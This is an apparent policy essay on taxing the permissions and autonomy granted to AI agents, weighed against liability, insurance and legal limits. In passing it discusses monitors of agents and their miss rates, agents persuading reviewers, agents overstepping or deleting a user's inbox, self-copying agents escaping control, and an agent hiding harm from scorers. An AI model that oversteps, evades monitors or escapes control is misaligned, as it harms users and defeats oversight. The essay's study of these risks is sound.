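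The evidence from real work is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own settings, though, and may have kept manual approval for riskier jobs. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, Anthropic's automatic reviewer missed 17%. The company says the reviewer shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. A reviewer from the same developer as the agent might also share the agent's flaws, which matters more for loss of control than for deleted files. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the reviewer to reduce the risk that the agent will persuade it to approve something.

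If the law gave automatic reviewers full credit, companies could install one that approved everything. The credit would be harder to abuse if it were proportional to the share of planted dangerous actions that a reviewer caught in tests the company didn't control. Human reviewers should have to pass the same tests.

### Splitting an agent and hiding its powers

Companies can pay less tax by splitting one agent into several whenever the law has an exemption or a surcharge. In the earlier example, five copies of a coding agent totalled 200 points under the multiplicative formula, or 40 each. If the law exempted agents below 50 points, the company could register each copy as a separate agent and owe nothing. A surcharge for dangerous combinations of powers, such as reading a database and sending email, would encourage companies to give each power to a different agent and let the two exchange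 messages.

Splitting work among several agents to pay less tax can also make the work riskier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models a chain of agents in which each handover loses a small share of what the person wanted. If the share is 3%, a chain of five agents loses about 14% and a chain of ten about 26%. To remove the incentive to split, the law could apply exemptions to a deployer's total across all companies under the same owner, and treat agents that can pass work to one another as one system.

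Some companies would set their agents' limits just below a tax threshold, but that isn't always avoidance. A retailer that cuts its limit from $5,000 to $49 has reduced the risk, even if its only reason was to pay less tax.

Authority that sits in ordinary software is harder to deal with. The retailer could take away the agent's access to the payment system and let it write "refund" in a spreadsheet. A simple program with no AI could then read the spreadsheet every hour and send the money. The agent's payment permission would be $0 on paper, but customers would get the same refunds, with no more human review than before.

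Programmers already do something like this, mostly for convenience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup file. Approving it looks routine but authorises whatever code is in the file. According to Anthropic, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had, by June 2026, written a rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules covered programs that run other code, such as Python, which in practice allows nearly anything. A tax return that listed the rules would make the agent look far more restricted than it was.

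The law could instead define a permission by its effect, so that an agent has permission to spend money if anything it writes can cause a payment that no person approves. This would cover the spreadsheet, but also a great deal of ordinary business. If an old ordering system buys stock based on an agent's sales forecast, the agent would be spending money under this test, and the company would owe tax on the ordering system's budget. Lawmakers would probably have to exempt programs with their own fixed limits and checks, and companies would then dispute what counts as a check.

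### Moving abroad

Faivre and Cen warn that companies may respond to AI taxes by restructuring or by moving computation abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) discusses an objection by Palmer Luckey, a defence-technology entrepreneur, that taxing AI at home makes untaxed foreign models more attractive. The paper proposes taxing AI value recognised within the country, with rules against shifting profits to low-tax companies elsewhere. Irwin and colleagues would similarly collect their token tax where customers use the tokens, wherever the model runs.

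A tax on permissions could follow the same principle and charge for authority over accounts and computers in the country, whoever runs the agent. If the retailer moved its refund agent to servers in Ireland, the agent could still send money from an American bank account, so the retailer would still owe American tax. This approach works less well for an agent that can run any code with an open internet connection, because its authority isn't tied to any one place.

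Relocation could also make the tax look more successful than it is. Suppose a country's agents total 100 points, and companies cut 20 by tightening permissions and move another 30 abroad. The official total would fall by half, but the risk to the world, and probably to that country, would fall by only a fifth.

### Agents without owners

In a 2023 column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *At what rate should we tax AI workers?*, the economist Tyler Cowen described a more radical way to avoid the tax. A person could set up an AI agent, then either renounce ownership and keep using its services tax-free or sell it to a shell company. Agents can also create other agents, which in his view may have no owner. He added that the problem grows as AI becomes better aligned, since an abandoned agent is only useful if it keeps doing what its former owner wants.

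Fagan's *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that ordinary property law settles most questions about who owns an AI agent. Because every chain of agents starts with a person, whoever owns an agent should also own the agents it creates, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. Ownership is harder to assign when nobody can trace an agent, because its owner lost it, another agent created it without identifying information, or someone built it to be untraceable. If such an agent runs on a server that only one person or company uses, Fagan would consider making that user the owner. If it runs on a shared cloud service, the first party to gain control of it would own it, and the government could pay a bounty when control is expensive to gain.

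Fagan and Cowen were writing about taxes on what agents earn. Under a tax on permissions, whoever claimed an agent would take on its tax bill. At the earlier rate of 10 cents a point, the coding operation owes $7,300 a year, so without a bounty, people would claim it only if it was worth more than that. The law could waive the tax for anyone who finds an ownerless agent and shuts it down. It should also punish abandonment severely, because nobody is responsible for correcting or stopping an agent without an owner.

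### Trading one quantity for another

Companies can also keep their agents' total power the same and shift it towards whatever the law taxes least. Suppose a job takes 12 hours of agent work and is easy to split up. The table shows the scores for three ways of doing it if the agents need a person's approval only when they finish.

| Arrangement | Tax on hours between checkpoints only | Tax on copies only | Tax on hours × copies |
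|---|---|---|---|
| One copy for 12 hours | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Four copies for 3 hours | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Twelve copies for 1 hour | 1 | 12 | 12 |

A tax on running time alone would encourage companies to run many copies at once, and a tax on copies alone would encourage long unsupervised runs. Taxing the number of copies multiplied by running time removes both incentives, provided the danger is the same whenever that total is the same. It may not be, because twelve copies that finish together give one clerk twelve things to check at once, while a single copy running for twelve hours has time to build on its own mistakes.

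Companies could also lower their tax by swapping tools. Under the scores of Narayanan and Nagaraj, described earlier, three tools that make reversible changes add 7.5 points, and one that takes irreversible actions adds 5. A deployer could therefore cut its score by replacing the three with a single tool that runs any code, which could do everything they did and much more. To prevent this, code execution would need a higher score than any set of narrow tools it could replace. Similarly, a tax on spending limits would push companies to give an agent the password to a cloud account, where it can rent computers and the company is billed at the end of the month.

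### When review costs more than it saves

Even an honest response can go too far. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* expresses its balance between harm and review cost as a formula. In slightly different notation, the expected cost of an action is

T(a) = r(1 − a) + d × a × (1 + βa)

where a is the share of actions the agent takes without review, r is the cost of reviewing one action, d is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The cheapest choice is a = (r − d) / (2βd), if that lies between 0 and 1. With β at 1.5 and a review costing $1, a company should leave 78% of actions unreviewed if the harm is 30 cents, 8% if it is 80 cents, and none if it is more than $1. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real deployment.

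Suppose each unreviewed action does 80 cents of harm, and the retailer bears 30 cents of it. The retailer considers only its own loss and leaves 78% of actions unreviewed, when 8% would be best overall. A tax of about 63 cents on each unreviewed action would bring the share down to 8%. (The example taxes each action for simplicity; a tax on granted autonomy would fall on the permission.) Now suppose a second agent has the same permissions but does only 30 cents of harm per unreviewed action, all of it to the retailer. No tax is needed, because the retailer already bears all the harm. The same 63-cent tax would cut the unreviewed share from 78% to 8% and raise the cost of each action, including harm, from 73 cents to 94 cents.

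The model also assumes that reviewers catch everything. Suppose the harm is $1.20 an action, 90 cents of it to outsiders. With perfect reviewers, a company should review every action, and a tax of 90 cents would make it do so. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and the errors they miss spread like unreviewed ones, the tax still makes the company review everything. The total cost is then $3.38 an action, compared with $3.00 for no review. An automated reviewer that caught 89% for the same $1 would reduce the total to $1.15. But if the law counted only human approvals, a company using that reviewer would owe the same tax as one with no reviewer.

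Slow review causes a similar problem. In the earlier example, 500 copies generate 4,000 questions a day, and one clerk can review only 12% of them. To review 92%, the retailer would need eight clerks. If it couldn't find or afford them, it would have to leave customers waiting or use its agents less.

### Who pays, and what work is lost

The deployer would pay the tax to the government, but others would bear part of the cost. Faivre and Cen note that AI companies may pass a tax on to consumers, business customers and smaller firms, depending on how easily buyers and sellers can go elsewhere. If a 1% rise in price leads sellers to supply 2% more and customers to buy 1% less, customers bear two-thirds of the tax. Developers would also bear some of it if deployers bought less from them. Small firms would probably do worse than large ones, which can spread the cost of a night clerk or a tax adviser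 over more agents.

A company that passed the tax on to its customers would still have an incentive to tighten its agents' permissions. If the retailer adds $1,000 of tax to its prices and then cuts the tax to $16 by tightening permissions, it keeps the difference, at least until competitors cut theirs too.

The most visible loss would be in output. Anthropic reports that its business customers who use automatic review complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). If automatic review accounts for that whole difference, companies that went back to manual approval would complete about 20% fewer. The true loss is probably smaller, because teams that switch early may already be faster, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their value.

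Overnight work would be affected most. The robotics company Nuro leaves research agents running until morning, when engineers review the results. If an agent had to stop every hour for approval and the last person left at 6 p.m., it would work until 7 p.m. and then wait until 9 a.m., doing one hour of work in fifteen. A company that wanted the results by morning would have to pay the tax or pay someone to approve the agent's work overnight.

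## Would a harm-indexed tax, liability, insurance or direct limits work better?

A tax on permissions charges the retailer for what its agent could do, whether or not the agent harms anyone. A government could instead tax the harm itself, let courts make companies pay for damage, rely on insurers to charge more for dangerous agents, or forbid the riskiest permissions. These approaches differ in what someone must know in advance, how they work when the damage is greater than the company can pay, and whether a company gains anything by being more careful.

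### An income tax that rises with harm

Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues (2025), in *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, propose taxing autonomous AI systems themselves. The law would treat each system as a legal person, as it does a corporation. The owner would be strictly liable for what the system did, even without carelessness, unless the owner put it in a shell company with no other assets. Most owners would presumably choose the shell, and the tax would fall on the income of the AI inside it.

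The tax rate would rise with a harm index similar to the environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings that investors use to compare companies. The owner would score its own system, for example by how often its output contains made-up facts, and the Internal Revenue Service would audit the score. The countries where the system's users live would collect the tax, because the AI has no fixed location. The tax would raise no money if it eliminated the harm.

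A harm-indexed tax rewards a wider range of precautions than a tax on permissions does. Suppose the shell earns $1 million a year and the tax rate runs from 10% for the best score to 50% for the worst. The owner could save up to $400,000 a year by training the system better, even if its permissions stayed the same.

The index works only for harms that happen often enough to count. An auditor can measure how often a chatbot invents facts, but no agent has yet caused loss of control on the scale that Stix and colleagues require, so every agent would score zero on that harm until a disaster happened. Avi-Yonah and colleagues suggest that the index could also draw on risk classes like those in the European Union's AI Act. Officials would then have to judge danger before any harm occurred, which is also the hard part of taxing permissions.

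Income is a poor base for this purpose too. The refund agent saves wages but sells nothing, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test and earned nothing, so even a 100% rate would have raised no tax. An owner could also shrink the shell company's income by charging it high licence fees. The shell would also make large disasters harder to pay for, because the victims of a $1.4 billion accident could claim only against a company whose one asset was the AI that caused it. Avi-Yonah and colleagues compare the shell to the way companies separated their asbestos businesses to limit their liability.

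The proposal covers any AI whose behaviour neither its programmers nor its owner can dictate, replicate or predict. Nearly every language model fits that description, whether it may issue refunds of up to $50 or $5,000.

In an interview with Michigan Law, Avi-Yonah said his biggest worry was who would set the scores. He would prefer an outside agency to the IRS, which would otherwise gain a great deal of power. He also described a version in which the AI has its own bank account and instructions to maximise the balance by lawful means, so that a lower tax rate would motivate it to do less harm. That seems unwise as a defence against loss of control, because it gives the agent money and the agent could raise its balance by hiding harm from the scorers rather than by doing less.

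### Paying for the damage afterwards

Liability requires the least advance knowledge, because a court can assess the damage after it happens. If companies always had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would weigh the cost of precautions against the cost of that harm, and no government would have to estimate a tax rate.

In practice, victims often fail to recover their losses. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, explain that a victim normally has to identify a harm, trace it to a company and show that reasonable care would have prevented it. Agents make this harder because several companies may have built parts of the system, the agent may have passed the work to other agents, and its behaviour may be so unpredictable that a court finds the harm unforeseeable. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim still has to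 find the right company. Lawsuits are also slow. Avi-Yonah and colleagues note that Google's copyright dispute with authors lasted a decade, during which its search engine became dominant.

Soder and colleagues would base liability partly on the agent's autonomy. They sort agents into five levels, according to how general their tasks are, who controls them and what tools they can use. Users would generally be liable for agents at levels 1 to 3, and developers would bear more of the liability at levels 4 and 5, where users have little control. The proposal is modeled on British law on automated vehicles, under which the person in the driver's seat is not responsible for how a car drives itself. An insurer pays the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

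The comparison with cars is imperfect because a manufacturer decides how autonomous a car is, while a deployer decides much of an agent's autonomy. The retailer could dismiss the clerk who approves refunds, which would move its agent up a level and pass some of its liability to the developer. It would therefore have less reason to keep the clerk. To avoid this, a law could shift liability only for autonomy that the developer built in and the deployer could not reduce. A tax on granted autonomy would also help, because it would charge the retailer for the added autonomy.

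Bankruptcy limits liability however well the courts work. Suppose a company worth $50 million runs an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $1.4 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1.4 million a year, but the company can lose only $50 million, so its own expected loss is $50,000 a year. It would refuse to spend $200,000 a year on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent seven times that much expected damage.

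*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) gets the same result from a formal model. When a developer never has to pay more than its sales revenue, a tax on the damage it actually causes does not make it careful enough. A charge on expected damage works better because the company pays it every year, while it still has money. In the example, a yearly tax of $1.4 million would make the $200,000 safeguard clearly worth buying. This is the main advantage of a tax on permissions over liability, if the government can estimate the one-in-a-thousand chance.

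### Insurance premiums

Insurance can turn the risk of a future lawsuit into a yearly bill. An insurer that covered the whole $1.4 billion would have to charge at least $1.4 million a year to break even. If it charged less for agents with narrower permissions, the premium would work much like a tax on permissions. The insurer would lose its own money if it set the rate too low, so it would have a stronger reason than a legislature to get the rate right.

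Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that insurers pricing coverage for an agent should give particular weight to its authority to move money, contact outsiders, change live systems or control machinery. Zhu would also have the price reflect safeguards such as approval checkpoints and the ability to undo an action.

There is little public evidence that insurers base premiums on an agent's permissions. According to Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*, the risk-analysis firm CyberCube says that insurers are watching whether agents have more access than they need, whether safeguards stop them before high-impact actions, and how well companies monitor them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures agents, lists permissions and human-approval points among the evidence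 that financial institutions might collect for high-risk uses. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's prices would reflect how safe a system is. These sources show that insurers are interested in permissions, but not that a retailer with a $50 limit pays a smaller premium than one with a $5,000 limit.

Some cover depends on tests of behaviour instead. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* describes a policy for ElevenLabs' voice agents, which insurers offered after AIUC's certification process tested the agents with more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, says in *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance* that it uses research findings when it prices AI risks. Zhu lists ten kinds of policy that could cover losses from agents and what triggers payment under each. Many cyber policies, for example, pay only after a security breach, so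 they might not cover losses from an agent's own bad decision.

Insurers have good reasons to be unsure about prices. Zhu notes that they have few records of past losses and that the technology changes too fast for old records to be a reliable guide. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li cites OpenClaw, an AI agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. An insurer with little evidence about how often such losses happen or what causes them can't say how much tighter permissions would reduce a customer's risk.

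Many insured companies could also have losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year. If all the companies use the same model and a single flaw causes every loss, the insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. A company may also monitor its agents less closely once it is insured.

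Insurers do not yet price much of this risk. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, cites an AIUC study estimating that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in policies not designed for them. Since January 2026, a standard form has let insurers exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. AIUC sells specialist cover, so it benefits if companies worry about these gaps.

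Companies that would go bankrupt in a disaster also have little reason to insure against the part of the damage they would never pay. A government could fix this by requiring insurance, as Britain does for automated vehicles. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI in the United States, along with strict liability for some harms. But a requirement works only if insurers are willing to sell the cover. AIUC's study, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, says policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. It suggests other arrangements for loss of control, such as a fund shared by frontier developers, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose money if a disaster happens) and government guarantees. None of these would help after a permanent loss of control, because no one would be left to compensate.

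### Limits set by law

A direct limit forbids a permission instead of charging for it. One common rule, least privilege, gives an agent only the permissions its task requires. Stix and colleagues would have a deployer ask whether the agent needs a tool at all, then consider every action the tool makes possible, and then use permissions to remove the actions the agent doesn't need. If the retailer's largest refund is $80, a $5,000 refund limit is hard to defend.

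The government needs less information for a limit than for a tax, because it must decide which permissions are too dangerous but doesn't have to express the danger in dollars. Least privilege is awkward as a legal rule, though, because the retailer could describe the task as paying any refund it might owe. A ban on specific permissions in specific places would be easier to enforce. For example, the law could forbid any agent to change the controls of a power station without a person's approval. An inspector would still need to verify the permissions, as with a tax.

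The EU's law bans some uses of AI, but Avi-Yonah and colleagues would not ban any category and think that fixed rules may hold back development too much. Avi-Yonah also doubts that governments can write such rules fast enough to keep up with AI.

A direct limit applies before any damage happens, so it can protect people from a company that could never pay for the damage. Fines for breaking the limit have the same problem as liability, since a $1 billion fine costs a company worth $50 million no more than a $50 million fine would. The government would need other ways to enforce the limit, such as the power to shut the agent down.

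A limit gives companies no reason to do better than it requires, and it ignores differences in their costs. Suppose two companies each run ten equally dangerous agents without supervision. Supervising an agent costs $20 a day at one company and $200 a day at the other. A rule that each must supervise half its agents would cost $1,100 a day in supervision. A tax of $100 a day on each unsupervised agent would also result in ten supervised agents, but for $200 a day, because the first company would supervise all of its agents and the second would pay the tax.

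| Instrument | What somebody must know in advance | If the harm exceeds the company's assets | Does safer conduct pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on permissions | The expected harm from each permission | The company has paid beforehand, but victims may get nothing | Yes, if it means narrower permissions |
| Harm-indexed income tax | How to score harm reliably | The shell has almost nothing to pay with | Yes, for harms that the index counts |
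| Liability | Very little, though victims must prove their case later | Victims bear the rest | Yes, up to the value of the company's assets |
| Insurance | The probability and size of claims | The insurer pays up to the policy's limit | Only if premiums depend on conduct |
| Direct limits | Which permissions are too dangerous | The limit still applies, but compensates nobody | Only until the company meets the limit |

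### When companies and regulators disagree about the danger

Any estimate of expected harm is open to dispute, and AI developers may believe their products are safer than a regulator does. Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer who expects less harm to others than the regulator does. The developer can release an AI product to everyone at once, or test it on a limited number of users and later expand or withdraw it. In the model, harm rises with the number of users.

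A tax on actual harm fails because the developer acts on its own forecast. A developer that is certain its product is harmless expects to pay no tax and releases the product to everyone.

A tax on the harm the regulator expects works better. It can stop a full release because the developer pays according to the regulator's forecast, not its own. But it distorts testing, because an optimistic developer thinks a test will probably clear its product for sale. It therefore values testing more than the regulator does and enrols too many users. Suppose 10,000 test users would certainly reveal how harmful the product is, 2,500 would have an even chance of revealing it, and 625 would have a one-in-four chance. If the regulator considers 625 users best, a developer that expects twice the benefit from what it learns would enrol 2,500 in this model.

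The regulator could correct this with an extra charge based on the developer's optimism, but only the developer knows what it believes, and every developer would claim to be pessimistic to pay less. The regulator therefore has to set one rate for all developers, which will be too low for the most optimistic and too high for others.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose two stages of regulation instead. First, the regulator either approves a product or caps the number of people who may test it. After seeing the results, it allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. An optimistic developer will use its whole allowance, so the regulator gets the test it wants without knowing what the developer thinks. The scheme also works when the developer couldn't pay for the damage. More than 50 financial regulators have set up similar arrangements, known as regulatory sandboxes.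 A regulator could let 600 companies run a new kind of agent without checkpoints for a year, then decide whether to allow it everywhere.

The result counts only against a tax with a constant rate per user. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax with a sudden jump, which takes all the revenue of a developer that departs from the number of users the regulator sets, would work as well as the two-stage scheme. They also measure success by society's beliefs about the harm, so if the developer's optimism is correct, the regulator will hold back useful products.

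For loss of control, the most doubtful assumption is that a regulator can end the harm by withdrawing the product. A cap on the number of testers would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's own tests. Tests of dangerous agents therefore also need limits on what the agents can access.

### A price or a fixed amount

In 1974, Martin Weitzman asked whether a government that doesn't know companies' costs should set a price, such as a tax, and let companies choose the amount, or fix the amount itself. The answer depends on whether a wrong price or a wrong amount would do more damage. When companies respond strongly to price, a small error in the price causes a large error in the amount. That error matters little if each extra unit does about the same harm, but a great deal if the harm per unit rises steeply.

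Suppose unsupervised agent time is worth $100 an hour to a company at first, and its value falls by $2 with each further hour in the day. If every hour does $80 of harm to others, ten hours a day is best. Either a tax of $80 an hour or a limit of ten hours a day would produce that result.

Suppose every hour is worth $10 more to the company than the government thought. Under the tax, the company runs the agent for 15 hours. If the harm is still $80 an hour, 15 hours is the best amount, and a ten-hour limit would lose $25 of net value a day. But suppose each hour after the twelfth does $1,000 of harm, because errors by then have spread to other companies' systems. The last three hours under the tax would be worth about $250 to the company and do $3,000 of harm. The ten-hour limit would prevent that harm and lose only about $16 a day, the net gain from the eleventh and twelfth hours.

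When the value and the harm of an extra hour both change at a constant rate, Weitzman's result for the average advantage of the tax over the limit is

Δ = σ² × (v − h) / (2v²)

where σ is the typical size of the government's mistake about the value, v is how fast the value of an extra hour falls, and h is how fast the harm from an extra hour rises. In the example with steady harm, σ is 10, v is 2 and h is 0, so the tax is better by $25 a day. If the harm from each extra hour rose by $6, the limit would be better by $50.

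Limits look better than a tax wherever a little more autonomy could make an agent impossible to stop, because raising the tax the next year can't undo irreversible harm. However, this argument assumes that the government knows roughly where the danger begins. If the point of no return were equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and 100 hours of autonomy, each extra hour would add the same one-percentage-point chance of reaching it. Expected harm would then rise steadily, and a tax would be better under Weitzman's formula.

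The government still has a reason to start cautiously, because it can relax a strict limit or lower a high tax after several safe years, but it can't undo a permanent loss of control.

### Paying for the right to do harm

One objection to any corrective tax is that people may treat paying it as permission. Managers who have paid the tax on an unsupervised agent may stop asking whether it is safe. A tax on soot is partly meant to work this way, since some coal is worth burning even after the owner pays for the damage. But no payment can compensate people for a small chance that everyone dies. The tax would also affect the richest developers least. A company that spends $70 million on a training run would hardly notice $7,300 a year for a team of coding agents.

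The best reply is that companies can already grant most of these permissions for free. A tax would make them pay, and it needn't legalise anything that another law forbids. A legislature could ban the most dangerous permissions, tax the rest, and state that paying the tax is no defence in court. The objection would be stronger if companies used the tax to argue against other rules, claiming that they had already paid for the risk.

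Another objection is that no tax can stop an agent that is already out of control. An agent that has copied itself onto strangers' computers won't pay the tax, and its former owner may not know where it is. Tax authorities also take months to act, while an agent can act in seconds. This is true, but it applies equally to lawsuits and insurance claims. A corrective tax has to work earlier, by reducing the number of agents with the permissions that make an escape likely or dangerous.

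Stix and colleagues expect the danger to grow as companies give more capable agents wider access. They describe a future "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, everything they need to cause loss of control, and a single malfunction could set it off. Making AI systems pursue the right goals would not remove the danger, because they could still malfunction. They recommend thorough tests before deployment, constant monitoring, and emergency plans that governments and companies can carry out quickly.

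A modest levy on permissions could pay for this work, similar to Faivre and Cen's idea of funding regulators from a tax on "high-risk deployments". The government would start from a budget, so it wouldn't need to estimate harm. Suppose it needed $100 million a year for inspectors, emergency teams and shutdown drills. If the country's agents came to 10 million points a day, as in the earlier example, the levy would be about 2.7 cents a point per day. The coding agent's owner would owe $2,000 a year and the read-only chatbot's owner $200.

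At that rate few companies would change their agents' permissions, so almost all the benefit would come from how the money was spent. The regulator might also come to depend on revenue from the permissions it polices, since banning unsupervised code execution would cut its income. The legislature could avoid this by fixing the budget first and resetting the rate every year. If the country's total points fell by half, the rate would double to about 5.5 cents and the regulator would still have its $100 million.
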